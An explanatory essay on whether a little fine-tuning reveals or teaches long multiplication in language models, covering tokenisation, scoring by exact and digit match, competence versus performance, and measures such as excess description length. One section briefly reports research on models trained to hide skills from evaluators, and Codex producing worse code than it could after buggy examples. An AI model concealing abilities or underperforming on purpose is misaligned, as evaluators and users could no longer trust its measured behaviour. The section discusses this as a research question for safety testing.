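# Does a small amount of training reveal or teach long multiplication in language models?

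## How language models multiply large numbers

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers adjust billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until it is good at predicting the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. It answers questions the same way, by producing one piece of text after another. Prose can often continue with any of several words, but every digit of a product must be correct. For years, language models were poor at long multiplication, which means multiplying numbers with several digits each.

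Liu and Low (2023), in *Goat*, tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on arithmetic problems. GPT-4 got 99.4% of products of two 2-digit numbers exactly right, but 0.0% of products of two 5-digit numbers. A much smaller model, also called Goat, got 96.7% of the same 5-digit products. Liu and Low had made Goat by training LLaMA, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, on about a million computer-generated arithmetic problems. The comparison was uneven because Goat wrote out its working and GPT-4 gave only the product, but Liu and Low report that asking GPT-4 to work step by step helped it only marginally.

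Those scores are now out of date. In an October 2026 test by Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon multiplied numbers of up to 20 digits without a mistake, with their reasoning modes on. But it is still not obvious where the skill came from in earlier models, where it had looked absent and then appeared after a modest amount of extra training.

### 397 × 4429 in written steps

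Goat's working for one product runs as follows.

```
397 × 4429
= 4429 × (300 + 90 + 7)
= 4429 × 300 + 4429 × 90 + 4429 × 7
= 1328700 + 398610 + 31003
= 1727310 + 31003
= 1758313
```

The larger number goes first and the smaller one is split into hundreds, tens and units, which leaves three terms to add instead of four. These terms, 1328700, 398610 and 31003, are called partial products. Each is the larger number multiplied by the hundreds, tens or units of the smaller one. Adding the first two gives a running sum of 1727310, and adding the third gives the answer.

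The column method taught in schools uses the same components in a different layout. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) uses the example 47 × 36. A pupil finds 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 30 = 1410, then adds them to get 1692. Another method splits 47 instead of 36, giving 40 × 36 + 7 × 36.

Work written out like this is called written steps (papers also call it a scratchpad or a chain of thought). It helps a language model because whatever the model has written becomes part of its input. Once 398610 is on the page, later steps can copy it instead of computing it again. Each step in the school method is also very small, involving only two digits and a carry, as *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) points out.

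Goat's steps are larger than that. Its line of partial products includes 4429 × 7 = 31003 with no working, and even this small product requires a carry from each digit to the next. The units give 63, so 6 carries to the tens, where 14 + 6 = 20. The 2 carries to the hundreds, where 28 + 2 = 30, and the 3 carries to the thousands, where 28 + 3 = 31. If the last digit of 4429 were 0, the answer would be 30940. The second digit of the answer, which the model writes almost at the start, therefore depends on the last digit of 4429.

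### The same product as a direct answer

In a direct answer the model gives 1758313 immediately, with no intermediate work on the page. Everything that the written steps laid out has to happen inside the network instead. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, set out one way to compute each digit. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, starting at 0, and call them *a*₀, *a*₁, … and *b*₀, *b*₁, …. Then for column *k* of the answer:

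- the column sum *s*ₖ adds up every product *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ with *i* + *j* = *k*;
- the digit of the answer is the last digit of *s*ₖ + *r*ₖ₋₁, where *r*ₖ₋₁ is the carry from the column to the right;
- the new carry *r*ₖ is whatever remains of *s*ₖ + *r*ₖ₋₁ once that last digit is gone.

For 397 × 4429 the calculation comes out like this.

| Column | Digit products | Column sum | Carry in | Total | Digit of answer | Carry out |
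|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7×9 | 63 | 0 | 63 | 3 | 6 |
| Tens | 7×2 + 9×9 | 95 | 6 | 101 | 1 | 10 |
| Hundreds | 7×4 + 9×2 + 3×9 | 73 | 10 | 83 | 3 | 8 |
| Thousands | 7×4 + 9×4 + 3×2 | 70 | 8 | 78 | 8 | 7 |
| Ten thousands | 9×4 + 3×4 | 48 | 7 | 55 | 5 | 5 |
| Hundred thousands | 3×4 | 12 | 5 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| Millions | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The calculation starts at the top of the table, but a model that writes numbers in the usual order must start its answer at the bottom, with the 1 and the 7, before it has written any of the carries above them. Without the incoming 5, the hundred-thousands column would come to 12 instead of 17, and the answer would start with the wrong digits. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024) gives this writing order as one reason why transformers, the type of network behind these language models, multiply inaccurately.

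Some digits take much less computation than others, though. Rounding the problem to 400 × 4400 gives 1760000, which already has the first two digits right. The last digit needs only 7 × 9. But the 8 in the thousands column depends on nine of the problem's twelve digit products, three in its own column and six to its right that affect it through carries. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) gives a similar example, 48 × 39 = 1872, where 8 × 9 alone fixes the final 2, but the 7 depends on 8 × 3, 4 × 9 and a carry. When Bai and colleagues trained a small transformer to give direct answers to 4-digit by 4-digit problems, it learned the digits at both ends and never learned the four in the middle.

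A correct leading digit is poor evidence that a model is multiplying. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that two sizes of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, correctly and confidently predicted the first digit of 592 × 392 = 232064 but could not predict the last, which requires only 2 × 2. Estimation would explain the correct first digit, since 600 × 400 also starts with a 2, but a working multiplication procedure would have produced both digits.

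### How numbers become tokens

Language models read and write text in pieces called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a group of digits. A program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens and passes the network an identifying number for each one, with no indication of which characters the token contains.

Tokenisers differ in how they split numbers. Most are based on byte pair encoding, which gives a token to any string that occurs often enough in a sample of text. This splits numbers haphazardly. Singh and Strouse (2024) note in *Tokenization counts* that 710 may have its own token while 711 does not. Developers have since made the splits regular in two ways. The first LLaMA models gave every digit its own token, so 74815 became 7, 4, 8, 1, 5. GPT-4 had a token for every string of one, two or three digits and split long numbers into groups of three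 from the left, so 74815 became 748 and 15.

Grouping digits from the left complicates place value, because a token's place value then depends on the length of the whole number. *IGC* (2025) observes this in Llama 3.1, which groups digits the same way. For example, the token 748 stands for 74,800 in 74815 but 7,480 in 7481. With single-digit tokens, place value still depends on the number's length, but each token always means the same quantity times a power of ten, and columns can line up one token to one token.

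Singh and Strouse measured how the grouping of digits into tokens affects addition. They gave the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sums of numbers with seven to nine digits, each preceded by eight solved examples. Without separators, 8302080 + 3529456 is split into 830|208|0 and 352|945|6, and the answer into 118|315|36, so the groups in the answer do not line up with the groups in the question. Commas, as in 8,302,080, make the groups start from the right. Adding them raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4, with no change to either model's weights. Other separators, such as #, worked about as well, and extra spaces that only lengthened the text brought no such gain, so the alignment of the digits is the most likely cause.

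Multiplication is harder still when tokens hold up to three digits. The answer 1758313 is then split into 175|831|3, and the model must compute 1, 7 and 5 in a single pass through the network. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) points out that a model with single-digit tokens only has to produce the next digit and can leave the rest for later passes. Three-digit tokens in effect turn the task into arithmetic in base 1000, as *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) shows formally for numbers grouped from the right. The multiplication table for three-digit symbols has a million entries, compared with 100 for single digits.

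Some developers keep the larger tokens because text then takes fewer tokens and the model is cheaper to run, according to *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* (2024). *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models use single-digit tokens, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models use tokens of up to three digits. It also cites controlled experiments in which models with single-digit tokens consistently did better at arithmetic.

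Reading numbers digit by digit helps a model multiply but doesn't guarantee accuracy. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested several small models on 16,991 products, the largest 3-digit by 4-digit, without letting them write out any working. Qwen3.5-0.8B and Google's Gemma 4 E2B both read numbers this way, but Qwen got 60.8% right and Gemma 28.8%.

### Terms for training and scoring

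A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token of text. Given "12 × 12 =", it may continue with 144, or with another exercise, as on a worksheet. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a narrower set of examples, such as ten thousand multiplication problems with their answers.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper form that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. Where a layer of the network multiplies its input *x* by a weight matrix *W*, LoRA makes the output

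*y* = *xW* + *s*(*xA*ᵀ)*B*ᵀ,

in which *A* and *B* are the added matrices and *s* is a constant. If *W* has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns it holds 1,048,576 weights. Added matrices of rank 16, meaning 16 by 1,024 each, hold 32,768 between them, about 3% as many. Mohsenvand's arithmetic adapter, of this rank, trains 10.2 million weights, or 1.2% of the model it sits on.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on its own attempts. For example, the model attempts 397 × 4429 several times, a program checks each final number against 1758313, and the training makes the successful attempts more probable.

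A model's measured skill depends on how its tokens are chosen as well as on its weights. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose that after "4429 × 7 = 3100" it gives 0.6 to the wrong digit 2 and 0.3 to the right digit 3. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the model would give the wrong answer, 31002, every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the model would give the correct answer, 31003, about three times in ten.

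The difference shows up in pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled attempts at a problem is correct. When each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which is 97% for *p* = 0.3 and ten attempts. The same model thus scores zero on the problem under greedy decoding and 97% under pass@10.

Answers can be scored by exact match, the share of problems on which every digit is right, or by digit match, the share of digits that are right. In March 2023 Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?*, asked ChatGPT for 71786 × 21638 and received 1,551,402,068. The true product is 1,553,305,468. Exact match is zero, digit match is six out of ten, and the answer is off by about 0.12%. The wrong digits are all in the middle of the number, where the column sums are largest.

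In May 2023, GPT-4 likewise had 0.0% accuracy but matched 47.9% of digits. That is well above what random digits would match, but it does not establish that GPT-4 had half of a multiplication procedure, because a rounded answer also matches some digits. For example, the answer 1760000 for 397 × 4429 matches two of the seven digits in the correct product, 1758313.

### The 2020 tests of GPT-3

It has been unclear what such scores mean since at least 2020, when OpenAI tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights and no specific training in arithmetic, on ten sets of 2,000 short problems. Only exactly correct answers counted. With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every 2-digit addition right, 80.2% of 3-digit additions, about a quarter of 4-digit ones and under a tenth of 5-digit ones. It got 29.2% of the multiplications right when both numbers were below 100.

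To check whether the model had memorised its answers, OpenAI's researchers searched the training text for their 3-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. They also noticed that in some wrong answers the model had failed to carry a 1, which suggests it was attempting the calculation. The search covered only two ways of writing each problem and did not include multiplication. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of 2-digit numbers, so a model might memorise their products. But there are 8.1 billion ordered pairs of 5-digit numbers, so a model that correctly multiplies nearly all of a random selection must be computing the answers somehow.

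The prompt also affected accuracy. On the same multiplication problems, GPT-3 scored 19.8% with no solved example, 27.4% with one and 29.2% with several. Its weights were the same each time, so at least part of the gain came from abilities it already had. We can't make the same inference when training changes the weights. If a language model that fails at long multiplication becomes accurate after a little fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the skill may have been latent, meaning that the weights already supported it but the model's ordinary output didn't show it. The model may instead have had only some of the parts, such as single-digit products and carrying, and no reliable way to combine them. Or the training may have taught it to multiply. Which of these happened, and can we tell from the amount of training?

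## What it means for a skill to be present but unused

Suppose a model answers 397 × 4429 with 1755313, which has one digit wrong, and after some fine-tuning it gets nearly every problem of that size right. The wrong answer has at least four possible explanations, and the fine-tuning would have done something different under each.

The model may have had no procedure for long multiplication. It could estimate the leading digits, get the final 3 from 7 × 9 and fill in the rest with plausible digits. In that case, the fine-tuning taught it to multiply.

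Before the extra training, the model may have been able to do single-digit products, addition and copying, but had nothing in its weights that reliably combined them. Asked for 4429 × 397, such a model might multiply 4429 by 3, by 9 and by 7 and add the results without shifting any of them, which gives 13287 + 39861 + 31003 = 84151. Every product and sum is correct, but the answer is about 21 times too small.

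The model may have had a procedure for long multiplication before the training but not used it. If a prompt asked for partial products, the model would write them down and add them correctly, but if the text stopped at "397 × 4429 =", it would answer directly and get the middle digits wrong.

Alternatively, the model may already have been using a sound procedure but making frequent mistakes. Multiplying two 5-digit numbers by the school method takes 25 digit products and roughly as many column additions, or about fifty steps. If each step has an independent 5% chance of error, the model gets all fifty right with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%. That probability rises to 60.5% with a 1% error rate per step, and to 95.1% with a 0.1% error rate. Fine-tuning that only lowered the per-step error rate could therefore look, when measured by exact match, like fine-tuning that taught the model to multiply.

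More than one of these explanations can apply to the same model. It might have a procedure for 3-digit numbers that it doesn't use but would rarely get wrong, and still make a mistake while working through almost every 8-digit problem.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists have long separated what a system can do from what it does on a given occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky called these competence and performance in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define the terms without assuming that a model has knowledge in the human sense. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task. Competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can pass a test without competence by cheating, or fail despite it because of nerves. *Agentic Large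 Language Models* (2026) likewise says that a single success or failure does not settle whether a language model has a capacity.

Millière and Rathkopf describe three ways a competent model can fail. One is that the test demands something irrelevant to the skill. For example, researchers can ask a model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English, or compare the probabilities it gives the two. The comparison often shows a better grasp of grammar than the model's answers do. The missing commas in Singh and Strouse's addition problems were a similar obstacle, since GPT-4 could add the same numbers once commas lined up the digits.

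A model can also have a skill but too little computation available to use it, like a student who fails a problem in her head but solves it with pen and paper. A language model is in that position when it has to answer directly, without writing out the steps. Finally, one process in the network can interfere with another. Small transformers trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock) kept making mistakes after they had formed a general method, because answers they had memorised earlier interfered with it. A model that has an exact method for multiplication but also tends to estimate could fail for the same reason.

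A model that has a procedure but doesn't use it clearly has competence without performance. A model that uses the procedure but often makes mistakes is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether "ideal conditions" exclude random error. We'd say that a tired pupil who makes mistakes can still multiply, but a model that gets one step in twenty wrong has nothing like tiredness to explain its errors.

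This distinction could be used to excuse any failure. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) sensibly proposes crediting a system with a capability despite a failure only if there is a plausible explanation of the failure that is better than the capability's absence. The need to answer directly is a good explanation when a model succeeds with written steps. But it doesn't explain GPT-4's failures in Liu and Low's test well, because asking for steps helped only marginally.

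Another proposal, in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), is to look for competence in the probabilities a model assigns to text and for performance in its response to a prompt. This works well for grammar but adds little for multiplication. The probability a model assigns to 1758313 right after the equals sign is just the chance that one sampled direct answer is correct, and it doesn't show what the model could do with written steps.

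### Tests for "capable"

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, gives two conditions in an appendix, either of which is enough to call a model capable of a task. The first is that someone can get the model to do the task by prompting it, altering its internals directly, or fine-tuning it on much less data than pre-training used. The second is that the model can do another task that requires this one.

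By the first condition, LLaMA seems to have been capable of long multiplication before Liu and Low fine-tuned it into Goat, because the million short problems they used are very little text compared with its pre-training data. But almost any fine-tuning would pass that test, including fine-tuning that taught the skill from nothing. To rule this out, the appendix admits only techniques that draw on latent capabilities "rather than adding new capabilities". The condition is then correct but circular, because applying it requires knowing whether the fine-tuning elicited the skill or taught it. The verdict also depends on the form of the answer. The University of Chicago reports that standard fine-tuning left models of 2 to 12 layers below 1% accuracy on 4-digit by 4-digit products.

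The second condition is difficult to apply because it's hard to know from outside what a task requires. For instance, a model could pass a test of checking products without being able to multiply, by using a shortcut called casting out nines. The shortcut is to add the digits of each number repeatedly until one digit is left. Both 397 and 4429 reduce to 1, so their product must too, and 1758313 does. Together with a check of the last digit, this catches about 89 in 90 random wrong answers.

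*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (intervening on the network's internal activity) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. So a model that fails under every prompt but multiplies after fifty training examples has a latent skill by OpenAI's condition and no skill by this one, even though the measurements are the same.

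Repeated sampling offers a third test. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat a problem as beyond a model if it produces no correct solution in 128 attempts, which puts its true success rate below about 2.3% with 95% confidence. They count a problem as reliably solvable once the success rate reaches one in eight. In their example, a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time gets all five right only 0.24% of the time, so it will probably score zero in 128 attempts. If training raises each step to 70%, the model gets all five right 16.8% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this a new capability, although training only improved steps that the model could already do sometimes.

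Wang and colleagues tested the idea by training Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with reinforcement learning on single operations in four artificial algebraic systems, then giving them problems with two to five operations. The product of the single-step success rates correlated with success on whole problems at 0.69 to 0.96. That is good evidence that small improvements multiply, but it doesn't settle whether the result is a new skill. Other researchers they cite would say that the training only brought out an ability the models already had. For multiplication, that label matters less than how reliably a model carries out the steps. A model that gets four steps in five right will complete fifty in a row about once in 70,000 attempts, but it would be misleading to group it with a model that has no procedure.

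Philosophers have adapted an older analysis of human ability to language models. In the original, a person can do something if she would succeed when she tried. The adapted version replaces trying with the condition that multiplying is the best explanation of the model's output. The model can multiply if, under some prompt and sampling method, it reliably gets the right product whenever that condition holds.

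Small changes to a problem can help show whether a model is multiplying or estimating. Replacing 397 with 398 in 397 × 4429 should change the answer from 1758313 to 1762742, while replacing "×" with "times" should leave the answer the same. A model that rounds both the 397 and 398 problems to 400 × 4400 will answer 1760000 each time, which shows that it is estimating. Its errors then don't count as failed multiplications. But if it estimates under every prompt, its answers can't show whether it is able to do long multiplication.

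This analysis separates an unused procedure from the other explanations, because one suitable prompt is enough to show the ability. A model that often slips or does not combine the parts of the procedure would fail the test even when it was clearly multiplying. The analysis also treats a fine-tuned model as a different model from the original, so success after a little fine-tuning is only indirect evidence about the original, which seems right.

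### A habit need not be a motive

Whether a model can't do something or just doesn't do it matters for safety, because a test of ordinary behaviour could miss a dangerous skill. Researchers have trained models to hide skills, as in *The Elicitation Game*, to test methods of finding them. Of the four explanations for failed multiplication, only an unused procedure resembles a model that can multiply but doesn't. In the other three cases, the model can't multiply reliably under any prompt.

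In the Codex appendix, OpenAI's researchers use their definition of "capable" to define a kind of misalignment. A model is misaligned if it gives one output when the user would prefer another, and it is capable both of producing the preferred output and of telling which of the two the user wants. The researchers tested Codex on 158 programming problems, some preceded by three correct solutions and some by three with subtle bugs. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap widened as the models got larger. Telling it to write correct code helped only a little. The researchers concluded that Codex was misaligned in this sense. They also suggest, as an intuition based on how Codex was trained, that it is better described as "trying" to continue the prompt than as trying to help the user.

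A base model that gives a direct answer to 397 × 4429 fits that description too. Ordinary text, such as a price list or an answer key, often gives a product without the working, so a direct answer is a likely continuation. If the model could also write out the steps and detect that the user wanted a correct product, it would count as misaligned under the appendix's definition. That seems too strong for a habit learned from such text, because the model could answer this way without preferring wrong answers. The definition has "various problems and subtleties", according to a footnote in the appendix.

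### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations predict different values of pass@k before training. If the model has no procedure, it can get the right answer only by luck. A model that estimated the first two digits of a 10-digit product and worked out the last one would have to guess the other seven, and would succeed about once in ten million attempts. If the model has a procedure but often slips, a success rate of 7.7% per attempt gives a pass@10 of 55% and a pass@100 above 99.9%. If the model has a procedure but doesn't use it, pass@k is low when it answers directly and high when it writes out the steps. Short problems are no use for this test because they are too easy to guess. A model that has to guess only the two middle digits of 47 × 36 = 1692 has a 63% chance of getting the answer at least once in a hundred attempts.

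A model that can do each step but doesn't combine them can also have a pass@k near zero. To distinguish this failure from slips in individual steps, researchers can test each step separately, with correct inputs, and multiply the success rates. If fifty steps each succeed 99% of the time, a model whose only errors were slips would solve about 60% of whole problems. A score of 2% would mean that it isn't combining the steps. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) formalises a similar comparison for models that handle images as well as text. It measures performance on a task as normally given, with correct answers to the preliminary tasks, and with false ones. For multiplication, supplying correct answers could mean giving the model the partial products 1328700, 398610 and 31003 and asking for the total.

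The number of training examples needed should also vary. A model with an unused procedure needs very few, because it only has to learn to start writing its working. *Bits That Count* reports that one training example is sometimes enough when a model already has a capability. A model that has the parts but doesn't combine them should need more, because the examples have to show the order of the steps and how to shift each partial product. A model with no procedure has the most to learn, though long multiplication is a short algorithm and might not take many examples. The number is hardest to predict for a model that makes slips, because it depends on how far the per-step error rate has to fall.

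If the skill or its parts come from pre-training, the same fine-tuning examples should work much better on some base models than on others, and poorly on a network with random weights. If fine-tuning teaches the whole procedure, the choice of base model should matter less, though it will still matter somewhat because a pre-trained model can already read the numbers and copy text.

Length generalisation is harder to predict. A model with an unused procedure should handle numbers longer than those in its new training examples, up to the length it could already manage with a suitable prompt. If the examples taught the procedure, it may work only at the lengths they covered. Slips should make accuracy fall gradually as the numbers get longer. Going from 5-digit to 10-digit numbers quadruples the number of digit products, so the accuracy of a model with an error rate of 1% per step would drop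 from about 60% to 13%.

| Explanation | pass@k before training | Examples needed | Dependence on base model | Numbers longer than in training | Learning curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | Near zero with any prompt | Most, though perhaps not many | Weakest | Sharp drop likely | Slow start, then a rise |
| Uncombined parts | Near zero on whole problems, high on single steps | Intermediate | Strong: depends on the parts | Parts carry over, the way of combining them may not | Short delay, then a steep rise |
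| Unused procedure | Low for direct answers, high with written steps | Very few | Strongest: works only if the procedure is there | Holds up to the length the base model can already manage | Immediate rise, levelling off near the accuracy that prompting reaches |
| Frequent slips | Rises steadily with *k* | Depends on the starting error rate | Strong: depends on the starting error rate | Gradual decline as steps multiply | Steady fall in the per-step error rate, steeper rise in exact match |

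The learning curve in the last column is easy to misread if exact match is the only score. On a fifty-step problem, cutting the per-step error rate from 10% to 5% raises exact match from 0.5% to 7.7%, and cutting it further to 1% raises exact match to 60.5%. A plot of exact match would stay flat and then jump, much like the plot for a model learning a procedure from nothing, even though the error rate was falling steadily.

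### "Already there" and "quick to learn"

The main objection to this scheme is that a skill that seems to be already present may just be one the model learns very quickly. Any fine-tuning builds on something in the weights, even if only the ability to read digits. If one model needs ten examples, another a thousand and another a hundred thousand, there is no obvious number at which eliciting stops and teaching begins. Counting trained weights instead of examples doesn't give an obvious cutoff either. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that the benefit of fine-tuning grew along a smooth logistic curve as the number of trained weights increased.

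The best reply comes from Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They argue that eliciting and teaching differ in the pattern of learning as well as in its amount. Their measure, excess description length, adds up how much worse the model did on each example during training than it does at the end:

EDL = Σᵢ (*ℓ*ᵢ − *L*).

Here *ℓ*ᵢ is the model's loss on example *i* just before it trains on that example, and *L* is the finished model's average loss on new problems. The loss, measured in bits, is the amount of information the model still lacks about the answer. A model that guesses four digits of a product at random has a loss of about 13 bits, or 3.3 per digit.

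In a hypothetical case, two models start with a loss of 13 bits per example. The first already has the procedure, and its loss falls to 6, 3, 1 and then 0 over four examples, for a total EDL of 23 bits. The second stays at 13 bits until it has seen a thousand examples and then falls to 0, for a total of 13,000 bits. The two models are equally accurate before training and equally accurate after it.

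Repeating the training with datasets of different sizes shows how the EDL per example changes. Donoway and colleagues expect it to fall as the dataset grows when a skill is latent, and to rise at first when training has to teach the skill. For the first model, it falls from 7 bits with one example to 5.75 with four and 2.3 with ten. For the second, it is zero with 500 examples, because the model has learned nothing useful yet, then rises to 13 bits with a thousand and falls to 6.5 with two thousand.

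They explain the difference with two simple models of learning. In the first, the learner already has several possible rules, and one example shows which to use. For a language model with an unused procedure, that example might be a single worked problem. In the second, the learner needs examples of many separate things before it can generalise. If single-digit products came up at random, it would take about 519 draws on average to see all hundred. A language model that still lacked a dozen of them would fail most 5-digit problems, so the early examples would barely raise its score.

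Layout complicates the pattern because a model quickly learns the required form of an answer, which can make EDL per example fall early even when the model still has to learn the task. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself. But when a model has a procedure it doesn't use, the layout is what it needs to learn.

This reply improves on counting examples but doesn't fully answer the objection. An initial rise that lasted only two or three examples would be almost impossible to detect, so a falling curve doesn't rule out very fast learning. A model that has the parts of a skill but hasn't combined them could also produce a pattern between the two. Donoway and colleagues preview stronger evidence from a companion paper. Teaching a model a skill beforehand, such as multiplication in operator notation, changed a later task from the teaching pattern to the eliciting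 one and cut the information required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The experimenters knew what the model had learned earlier, but nobody can know this so directly for a skill picked up in ordinary pre-training. EDL also depends on the training method, so fair comparisons must keep the method fixed. The analysis covers only supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

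## Measuring errors step by step

To distinguish a model that often makes mistakes in following a procedure from one that has no procedure, we need to know how often a whole calculation should succeed for a given success rate per step.

Suppose a model gets any single step right with probability *p*, however many steps it has already done. It gets two steps right with probability *p* × *p*, three with probability *p*³, and all *N* with probability *p*ᴺ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this formula to find the number of steps *H* at which the success rate falls to a chosen level *s*:

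*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

For the fifty or so steps of a 5-digit by 5-digit product, the two formulas give these results.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of getting all fifty steps right | Steps at which success falls to one half |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 98% | 36% | 35 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 |

A rise in accuracy from 90% to 98% would look modest on a test of single steps. On whole problems, though, the model would go from about one right answer in two hundred to more than one in three, a large enough gain to look like a new skill.

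The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that a mistake doesn't make later mistakes more likely, and that the model never corrects one. Sinha and colleagues use these assumptions only as an illustration, and all three are doubtful for language models.

Steps can differ greatly in difficulty, for instance. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a network with about 10.6 million weights that wrote out 983 × 43 as (900 + 80 + 3) × (40 + 3) and then multiplied the parts in pairs. It got the single-digit products right and added the correct number of zeros, but it usually failed when it had to sum up to nine terms in one line without a running total. Its exact match on multi-digit multiplication was 0.0%, although it could add two numbers almost perfectly. If 49 of 50 steps always succeed and one always fails,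 the average accuracy per step is 98%. The formula would predict a 36% success rate, but the true rate is zero.

### Jumps in exact match

Some abilities seem absent from small language models and then appear suddenly in larger ones. Researchers call these emergent abilities, and GPT-3's arithmetic was a prominent example. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the scoring method often creates the jump.

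The compounding formula can be applied to the digits of the answer. If a model gets each of *L* digits right with independent probability *p*, its exact-match accuracy is about *p*ᴸ, and its average number of wrong digits is *L*(1 − *p*). For a 4-digit answer, as *p* rises from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, exact-match accuracy rises from 0.8% to 6%, 24% and 66%, which looks like a sudden improvement. The average number of wrong digits falls linearly, by 0.8 at each step.

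Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion weights. The models multiplied 2-digit numbers and added 4-digit numbers after seeing two solved examples. Exact match on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. The researchers then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn an answer into the correct one, and the improvement became smooth. They also generated more test problems, because a model that rarely succeeds may get nothing right on a small test. For example, a model with 0.8% exact match has a two-in-three chance of getting all of fifty problems wrong. With more problems, every model scored above chance.

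*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) found a similar jump when it tested 19 models on multi-step problems. Scores stayed near zero up to a certain amount of training computation, then rose sharply. One part of the test ended with a simple division, which few people would call an emergent ability, so the paper suggests that errors accumulating over the steps produced the pattern.

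The choice of score doesn't explain every jump, though. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured performance on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, with continuous scores such as the probability a model gives to the right choice. Even on these scores, performance started to improve only once the model's pre-training loss had dropped below a threshold. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also concludes that continuous scores smooth out only some jumps.

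A less encouraging possible explanation for the smooth multiplication curve is that larger models get fewer digits wrong because they estimate products more closely, without improving at any step of long multiplication. Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote that the digits of an answer aren't independent. Their *p* is also the accuracy of a digit in the answer, and when a model answers directly, a digit is very different from a step of the calculation.

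### Why digit match is not step accuracy

GPT-4 matched 47.9% of the digits in 5-digit by 5-digit products. If that were its accuracy per step, it would get fifty steps right about once in ten quadrillion attempts. But a model with no procedure for long multiplication could score nearly as well. If it estimated the first three digits of a 10-digit product correctly, worked out the last one and guessed the other six, it would match 46% of the digits on average.

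Digit match can also be far too low. If a model's only mistake in computing 397 × 4429 is not shifting the partial products, it gets 84151. The correct answer is 1758313, which has no digit in the same place as 84151, whether the two numbers are aligned on the left or on the right.

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, calculated which digits a model could get without doing the whole multiplication. They used relative information gain, the share of the uncertainty about an output digit *Y* that disappears once some input digits *X* are known:

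(H(*Y*) − H(*Y*|*X*)) / H(*Y*),

where H is the uncertainty in bits. For 5-digit by 5-digit products, the last digits of the two factors remove all the uncertainty about the last digit of the answer. The first digits remove 79% of the uncertainty about the first digit of the answer but only 9% for the second. For the digits in the middle, no pair of input digits removes more than 1%. GPT-4, ChatGPT and GPT-3 behaved accordingly. They often got the first digits, the last digits and the number of trailing zeros right in answers that were wrong as a whole.

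A digit that is easy in principle can still be hard for a particular model. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2024) reports that Llama 2-13B gave the correct last digit of 5-digit by 5-digit products an average probability of 0.13, hardly better than a random guess. When the researchers supplied all the correct digits before it, the probability rose to 0.43. For Mistral-7B, it rose from 0.22 to 0.55. The last digit depends on the same two input digits either way, so the model's accuracy on it must also depend on the digits already written.

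Wrong digits can carry information too. Bolton and colleagues found that 92.7% of 3,542 wrong tens digits in Qwen3.5-2B's direct answers matched the correct digit in being odd or even, compared with 44.4% expected by chance. Of the wrong digits, 64% in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column were off by exactly one, and the model's wrong answers were on average 1.1% away from the true product. The model apparently had partial information about digits that digit match counts as wrong. This odd-even pattern in the tens digit was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma, so it isn't a general feature of how language models multiply.

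### Multiplication as a computation graph

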